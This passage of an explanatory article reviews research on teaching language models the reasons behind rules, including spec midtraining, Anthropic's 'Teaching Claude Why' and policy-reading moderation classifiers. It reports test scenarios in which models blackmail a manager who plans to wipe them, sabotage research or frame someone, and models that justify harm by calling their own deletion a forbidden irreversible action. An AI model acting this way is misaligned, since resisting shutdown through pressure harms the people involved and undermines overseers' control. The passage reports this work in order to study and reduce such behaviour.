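| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
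| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for the same result. Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer, while Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. These figures don't include the documents, which came to 41 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

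The advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations grew towards 80,000. On Qwen3, ordinary training with written reasoning caught up, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. Scores this close to perfect can't show which method is better, so it is unclear whether the documents would still help in larger-scale training.

### More reasons or more rules

A developer can add more detailed rules instead of explaining the existing ones. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one divided them into many subrules. The second and third specs were equally long, and all three models trained on the same amount of text. Both the explanations and the subrules reduced harmful actions.

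Explanations were more effective than subrules at reducing one failure, in which a model's output justifies harm by reinterpreting a rule. For example, the output might include the claim that deleting the model is an irreversible action of the kind a rule forbids. For Qwen2.5, this failure appeared in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

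The Decoder reports that concrete guidance worked better than general principles such as "behave like an ethical human". A principle that broad leaves the model to work out what an ethical human would do in an unfamiliar case, which is the judgement the developer wanted to teach.

### Right answers with and without good reasoning

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe similar experiments at Anthropic on its model Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged the results of three tests with fictional scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In the blackmail test, the model reads emails showing that a manager named Kyle plans to wipe it and is having an affair. It can threaten to reveal the affair unless he drops the plan.

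Before further training, the model misbehaved in 22% of runs. The researchers generated scenarios very similar to the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethical reasons, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%. The assistant made the right choice in both sets of transcripts, but explained it more fully in the second.

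In a third set of data, which looked much less like the tests, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a careful answer. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the tests, and the model did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

Claude produced the advice by drafting each answer and then rewriting it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in view. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, close to the original 22%. Conversations about ethical dilemmas therefore did little to reduce misbehaviour unless the answers were good.

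The effect of the reasons is harder to determine, because rewriting an answer can also make it clearer, more cautious or more consistent. A stricter test would keep each decision and its tone but replace the good reasons with irrelevant ones of the same length. The cheese experiment comes closer to isolating the reasons, since both models had the same fine-tuning data and differed only in the explanation.

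*Teaching Claude Why* also gives an example of how training on cases close to a test can hide a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the tests of harmful behaviour, so those tests can't measure further improvement. Kutasov and colleagues say the score doesn't guarantee safety in other situations.

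These results may not apply to classifiers. A model that blackmails Kyle may be able to identify blackmail as wrong, whereas a classifier that calls a camel a cow has usually failed to recognise the camel. Teaching reasons might change how a model uses its knowledge without improving its ability to recognise anything. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic developed these methods and ran many of the tests itself.

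### What independent researchers found

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments on model spec midtraining and confirmed the main results for the email assistant. The models released by the original team took harmful actions in 3% and 11% of runs, close to the published figures.

The cheese results were less consistent. Documents that praise America can make a model more pro-American by themselves, without affecting what it learns from cheese. To separate the two effects, the researchers calculated

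interaction = effect of the documents with cheese training − effect of the documents without it

If the documents raise pro-American answers by 20 points in both cases, the interaction is 0. Across six models and two explanations, six of the twelve interactions were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. For the Llama model, the interaction was 0.16 for the American explanation and −0.04 for affordability. The researchers lacked some of the original data and scoring code, so differences in method may partly explain these results.

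The researchers also built a new test around an invented shipping business, in which a model assigns crews to voyages. One set of documents described clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. Another described clerks who follow a charter, weighing skill and favouring crews with fewer voyages that year. The models then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which both methods led to the same crew. In later cases where the methods led to different crews, the model given the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model given the cost documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

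The explanation had worked, but it was easy to override. When the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones that chose the cheapest crew instead of following the charter, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

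The odds formula suggests why so few examples could matter. Suppose an explanation gives odds of 99 to 1 for the charter, and the assumed error rate in the demonstrations is 1%. A demonstration that fits only the cost rule is then 99 times as likely under that rule as under the charter. The first such demonstration makes the odds even, and the second makes them 99 to 1 against the charter. The 8,028 demonstrations that fit both rules don't change the odds. Networks don't carry out this calculation, but the cost rule fitted every demonstration, while a model that followed the charter would have had to memorise 164 exceptions.

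A few correctly labelled edge cases that conflict with a wrong or badly written explanation can stop a model from following it, but a few labelling mistakes can also undo a good explanation. The documents partly protected the email assistant from bad demonstrations. When 2% of Qwen2.5's demonstrations showed bad behaviour, it took harmful actions in 31% of runs, compared with 65% without the documents. At 20% bad demonstrations, it did as badly as the original model.

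Baines and colleagues also tested whether models would follow rules they had only read about. In one experiment, the demonstrations covered five of the charter's seven rules. Documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules without worked examples.

In another experiment, the researchers invented a version of Python and demonstrated only some of its rules. After training on documents about the language, the largest model used the undemonstrated rules about 75% of the time. Fine-tuning it on the demonstrated rules lowered this to about 50%. Most of these experiments used only one training run per setting, and both worlds were fictional and fairly simple.

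Later training can also erase the documents' effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behaved well. The effect mostly disappeared after training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, and on tests of agents the model did no better than one that hadn't been trained on the documents. By contrast, in Anthropic's experiments, Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. The results may be compatible, because OpenAI's documents described invented scenarios instead of explaining a spec, and its later training included no safety examples, whereas Anthropic's rewarded harmless behaviour. The effect of teaching a model explanations may last only if later training supports it.

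Reinforcement learning, like training on explanatory documents, can produce broad improvements. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good behaviour in realistic scenarios and reported gains beyond the subjects used in training.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a developer also can't predict the side effects of teaching a value from the value's written description. The researchers fine-tuned models on single values from a list of 66 in Anthropic's constitution and measured how behaviour related to the other values changed. These changes had a correlation of only 0.05 with the similarity between the two values' written descriptions, compared with 0.45 for the similarity between the model's internal activity when applying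 the two values. The models were trained on examples rather than explanations, so the study doesn't test midtraining directly.

### Classifiers that read a policy

A developer can also supply the explanation when the model classifies something. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models that read a written policy and a text, reason about how the policy applies, and give a label. The developer can change a rule or add a class by editing the policy, without collecting labels or retraining. A developer could give the cow and camel classifier its missing llama class by describing a llama.

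OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports a test in which models apply several policies to each text. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 and 32.5% for the model it came from. These scores look low because an answer counts only if it is right under every policy. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right on each of seven policies would score 48%.

OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than models that reason from the policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the company's reasoning models when a subject is nuanced, speed matters less and labelled examples are scarce, as they often are for a new or rare kind of violation.

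The other drawback is that reasoning takes computing power and time. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning in some launches. To save time, the company uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its policy-reading model should check. This brings back the problem of edge cases, because if a small classifier confidently passes an unusual harmful post, the model that might have caught it never checks it.

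A classifier of this kind can be small. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 0.3 billion parameters that takes descriptions of the classes as part of its input, and reports that it approaches the accuracy of models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. But a short description of a class contains much less than a full policy with reasons and exceptions.

Google's ad moderation system retrieves relevant examples for each ad and passes them to a language model, along with information about the reasoning behind their labels. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach generalises better than conventional classifiers and can start enforcing a rule against a new kind of violation within days. With ordinary training, Google would first have to collect enough examples of the violation.

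*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared written policies with example decisions on posts from Bluesky, a social network. The table shows results for 1,000 random posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were harmful, recall is the share of harmful posts that the system flagged, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

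| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 with full policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 with example decisions | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Llama 4 with full policy | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard with Bluesky's policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Llama Guard with its own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Bluesky's existing system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Only 27 of these posts were harmful, so the figures are rough. Gemini 3.5 caught about 18 of them, so its true recall could plausibly be between about 48% and 81%.

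Llama Guard is the clearest example of a trained classifier being given a new policy. Its makers fine-tuned it on a fixed list of harms. Giving it Bluesky's policy improved its performance, but it still did worse than Llama 4, the general model it was built from. Llama Guard is also smaller, which may explain some of the gap.

For Gemini 3.5, example decisions worked as well as the written policy but cost 2.7 times as much, because the model had to process ten examples of each kind of violation for every post. For GPT-5.6, they cost 32 times as much.

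The researchers also tested the reasons for Bluesky's policy separately from its detailed rules. Adding reasons to the basic definitions helped some models, but adding detailed rules helped all of them and roughly halved the share of posts they flagged. Reasons did relatively better in the email test, perhaps because the assistant there could benefit from misreading a rule. A model that checks posts gains nothing from misreading one and mostly needs the boundaries spelled out.

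Someone still has to write the policy, but a program can help. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that drafts one from web searches and a short description of the subject. Models did better with the full draft than with definitions or examples alone, and in several subjects they did about as well as with rules written by experts. But the program can't find out from web searches what a particular developer wants in a disputed case.

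### Which cases still need labels

A sceptic could say that principles settle only cases that were already easy. The instruction "count the livestock" rules out a fibreglass cow, but few people would have counted one anyway. It doesn't settle whether to count a neighbour's cow that has strayed into the field, so somebody still has to label that case.

Adding principles can make this worse, because they can conflict. The 66 values that Liu and colleagues took from Anthropic's constitution form 2,145 pairs. After leaving out pairs with very similar wording, the researchers built more than 11,000 scenarios in which two values supported different actions. Describing each value separately doesn't determine which should take priority in any of these scenarios.

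The Bluesky experiment supports the sceptic too. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 had the same 177 rules but sometimes gave the same post different labels. For posts that one model labelled rude and the other safe, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen3.5 more often cited the exceptions. The policy didn't settle these cases for people either, since two of the researchers agreed only weakly on which model had made the better decision (kappa = 0.27). These disagreements count against Loosemore's hope that many weak constraints would together lead to the right answer.

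In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu rely on labelled cases instead. They argue that models that read policies can judge the same borderline post differently on different occasions. Their system compares a new post with a library of 40,000 past cases and finds the 16 most similar. Each of these that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label. If none is similar enough, the system refers the post to a person.

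When the policy changes, staff relabel the affected cases instead of retraining the system. In tests on posts that set men and women against each other, the system did better than both models that read instructions and fine-tuned models. But the company designed both the system and the test. A change of policy also altered the labels of 10,000 of the test's 50,000 posts, and a written policy is meant to avoid relabelling on that scale.

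Showing a model similar past cases doesn't always help. When Majumdar and colleagues gave language models the past violations most similar to each post, the models flagged too many harmless posts. Typical violations worked better as examples. The language models interpret the precedents they are given, while Xiaohongshu's system counts precedents as votes and ignores those that aren't similar enough.

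The principles are useful even though, as the sceptic says, hard cases need decisions. If a stated purpose settles 900 of 1,000 kinds of edge case, people have to label examples of only the other 100. They can also record a reason with each decision. If the farmer excludes the neighbour's cow because she is insuring only her own animals, the same reason excludes the neighbour's sheep. She would still need to test whether the model applies that reason, since the models in the charter experiment followed rules that hadn't been demonstrated only about half the time at best.
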